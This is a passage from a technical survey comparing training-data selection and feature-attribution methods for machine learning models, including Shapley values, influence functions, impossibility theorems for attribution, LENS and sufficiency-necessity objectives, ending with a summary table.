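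The paper also shows that submodularity can fail in real learning problems. When a model has to learn a boundary, examples near it can be much more valuable together than separately, and the paper constructs a case in which even greedy selection has no useful guarantee. It recommends removing duplicates, checking that the data cover the main kinds of input, and only then selecting by score.

Experiments on real data have also given mixed results. According to Tian and colleagues, earlier studies found that Shapley values selected good training sets when the data contained noisy examples, but sometimes did no better than random choice. They attribute this to the usual practice of scoring examples by their effect on average validation accuracy. Two training examples can have the same score whether they help with the same validation inputs or different ones, but choosing both is worthwhile only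 if they help with different ones.

Tian and colleagues' method, NASH, therefore computes Shapley values separately for each validation input. They assume that, for a single input, any training example that has an effect either always helps or always harms. Under this assumption, they prove that the sum of a subset's Shapley values is a good guide to whether the model gets the input right. NASH then combines the sums using functions that level off, so that further help with an input the model already gets right counts for less, and selects examples greedily. They report much better selections with little extra computation. The improvement comes from giving each example a separate score for each validation input, instead of one overall score, and from rescoring after each choice.

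### Impossibility results for feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether scores can tell a user what would happen if a feature of the input changed. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output on a chosen baseline.
- It is *linear* if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

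Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Two lending models use income as their only feature. Both give an applicant with no income a score of 0 and an applicant with an income of 50,000 a score of 0.5. In the first model, the score rises steadily with income. In the second, it peaks at an income of 30,000 and then falls. With zero income as the baseline, completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.5 in both models, so the applicant earning 50,000 can't tell from the attribution whether a higher income would raise or lower the score.

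Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any complete and linear attribution method, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than guessing, either on whether raising a feature raises the output or on whether the output responds to the feature at all. This holds if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, and the baseline includes inputs far enough from the one being explained. In their experiments on eight datasets, the methods also did poorly on average.

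A score of zero can also be misleading. One study of clinical trials took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. But suppose the output is 0 with neither d nor e present, 0.4 with only d, 0.9 with only e, and 0.5 with both. Element d raises the output by 0.4 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.4 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet removing d when both are present raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9.

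The guarantee fails because it has to hold for every model in the class. Attributions do work for linear models, and an ordinary gradient correctly predicts the effect of a very small change. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model on many altered inputs.

This argument supports direct tests, but it doesn't favour subsets over attribution scores. Even if income alone is sufficient for the prediction when the other features are masked, the applicant still doesn't know how a higher income would affect it.

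### The case for scores

Computing scores can take much less computation than searching for subsets. Leave-one-out scores for n elements take n + 1 evaluations of the set function, while the sufficient-subset search takes n(n + 1)/2 to find its first subset. For training examples, influence functions also avoid the n retraining runs. Exact Shapley values take far more computation than any of these, but one can estimate them by sampling orders of the elements and stop when the estimates are good enough.

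Attribution scores also show how much each word matters. A subset of ten words doesn't rank those words or show whether an eleventh was nearly included.

A further advantage is that Shapley values follow from stated axioms. They are the only scores that satisfy all of these:

- The scores sum to the full output.
- Interchangeable elements get equal scores.
- An element that never changes the output gets zero.
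- If two set functions are added together, so are their scores.

The second axiom matters when people are paid for their data. In the three-element example, a and b are interchangeable, but a search for a flipping set might return {a, c}. If a and b were records from two different people, paying only for the records in that set would reward one person and not the other for identical contributions.

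The Shapley axioms determine how to divide a model's output among its features, but not how to compute the output when features are missing. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, note that different ways of sampling the missing values have produced incompatible versions of SHAP.

### Combining sufficiency with necessity

Watson and colleagues give each subset two graded scores. Its *sufficiency* is the probability of the decision when the subset is present, and its *necessity* is the probability that the subset is present when the model makes that decision. If each element of the three-element example remains with probability one half, five of the eight equally likely subsets give a "yes". {c} has a sufficiency of 1 because every subset containing c gives a "yes", and a necessity of 0.8 because c is in four of the five. The pair {a,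 b} also has a sufficiency of 1, but its necessity is only 0.4 because it is in two of the five. Each of the five contains {c}, {a, b} or both.

When the set function is the probability of the decision, a Shapley value is the average amount by which a feature raises a subset's sufficiency. Watson and colleagues argue that reporting the subsets that reach a threshold is more informative than averaging over all subsets. Their method, LENS, tests every subset and returns all the minimal ones that reach the threshold. On credit applications and spam emails, its best subset of each size from one to nine had a higher sufficiency than the same number of features ranked highest by SHAP. An exhaustive search for sufficiency should find better subsets if they exist, so the comparison is useful for showing that SHAP's ranking left room for improvement.

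Watson and colleagues also used LENS to analyse the text "read book forget movie", which a network had wrongly classified as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough for the positive prediction, and replacing any one of them reversed it. Testing every subset is feasible only for small inputs, so for the spam emails they reduced each message to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

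*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* defines necessity differently: removing the subset should return the output to its baseline. It looks for a subset S of limited size that minimizes

α × |v(all) − v(S)| + (1 − α) × |v(all without S) − v(none)|,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between sufficiency and necessity. If the minimum is ε, the error in sufficiency is at most ε/α and the error in necessity at most ε/(1 − α).

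In the three-element example with α at one half, {a, c} scores 0, the best possible, while {c} scores 0.4 and {a, b} scores 0.5. The greedy search for image regions, whose objective has a keep term and a remove term, also found {a, c}. The two objectives rank subsets identically when α is one half, provided that every output lies between the outputs for the empty and full sets.

This objective also gives a lower bound on the Shapley value of S when S counts as one player and everything else as the other. The bound is the difference between the full and baseline outputs, minus the objective at equal weights. In the example, this Shapley value is 0.5 for {c} and 0.9 for {a, c}. Scoring whole groups shows the interaction between a and c, which their separate scores do not show.

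The paper applies the idea to images by replacing the subset with a continuous mask and adding L1 and total-variation penalties. On 20 brain scans, sufficient masks marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while necessary masks covered at least part of every haemorrhage. The paper also made masks from the scores of several attribution methods by keeping everything above a cut-off. Many of these masks were sufficient, but none of the methods reliably produced necessary ones. A doctor checking which areas a model identifies as bleeding would probably want the necessary mask, because a sufficient mask can leave haemorrhages unmarked when one is enough for the diagnosis.

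### From training examples to their features

Koh and Liang's formula for edited examples is one way to find which part of an influential training example mattered. It can estimate how masking a word in a training review would change the test prediction.

For a logistic regression on word counts, the influence score also splits exactly into one part per word. The gradient on a training review is its word counts multiplied by the model's error on that review, so each word contributes separately to the inner product. In the film-review example, the split could show which shared words linked the hostile review to the misclassified one. A word's part of the score does not quite equal the effect of masking that word, because masking also changes the model's error on the review.

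### The main methods compared

In this table, a regulariser is anything that keeps the solution small, smooth or stable:

| Method | Elements | Question answered | Regulariser | Stopping rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Training examples | What would change without this example? | Damping | None; scores every example | Correct to first order at the minimum of a strictly convex loss |
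| Shapley value | Either kind | What does this element add on average? | None | None; scores every element | The only scores that satisfy the four axioms |
| Summed influence | Training examples | Which group would change the result? | None | Budget or predicted change | Refitting gives a lower bound on the largest change |
| Adaptive selection with refitting | Training examples | Which group would change the result? | None | Budget or observed change | Finds the best pair in some regressions |
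| Exact search | Observations in a linear regression | Which k observations most affect a coefficient? | None | The set stops changing | Best set of size k |
| Datamodels | Training examples | Which examples predict the output across random subsets? | L1 penalty | Best fit to held-out models | None for the chosen set |
| LIME | Input parts | Which parts predict the output near this input? | L1 penalty | K parts selected | None |
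| Sufficient-subset search | Input parts | Which parts preserve the decision? | None | Output reaches τ | Dropping any single part loses the decision |
| Anchors | Input parts | Which rule usually preserves the decision? | Preference for short or widely applicable rules | Estimated precision reaches a threshold | True precision reaches it with high probability |
| Formal sufficient reason | Input features | Which values fix the decision? | None | No feature can be dropped | Decision holds for all other values |
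| LENS | Input features | Which minimal subsets make the decision likely? | Preference for smaller subsets | All subsets checked | Finds all of them if the probabilities are exact |
| Extremal mask | Image pixels | What is the smallest area that preserves the output? | Fixed area and smooth masks | Output reaches a set level | None unless the optimizer finds the best mask |
| Greedy region ranking | Image regions | Which regions matter most when kept and removed? | Coarse regions | All regions ranked, or a set output reached | None in general |
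| Combined objective | Input parts | Which subset is both sufficient and necessary? | Size limit; L1 and total variation for images | Size limit reached | Errors of at most ε/α and ε/(1 − α) at the exact minimum |
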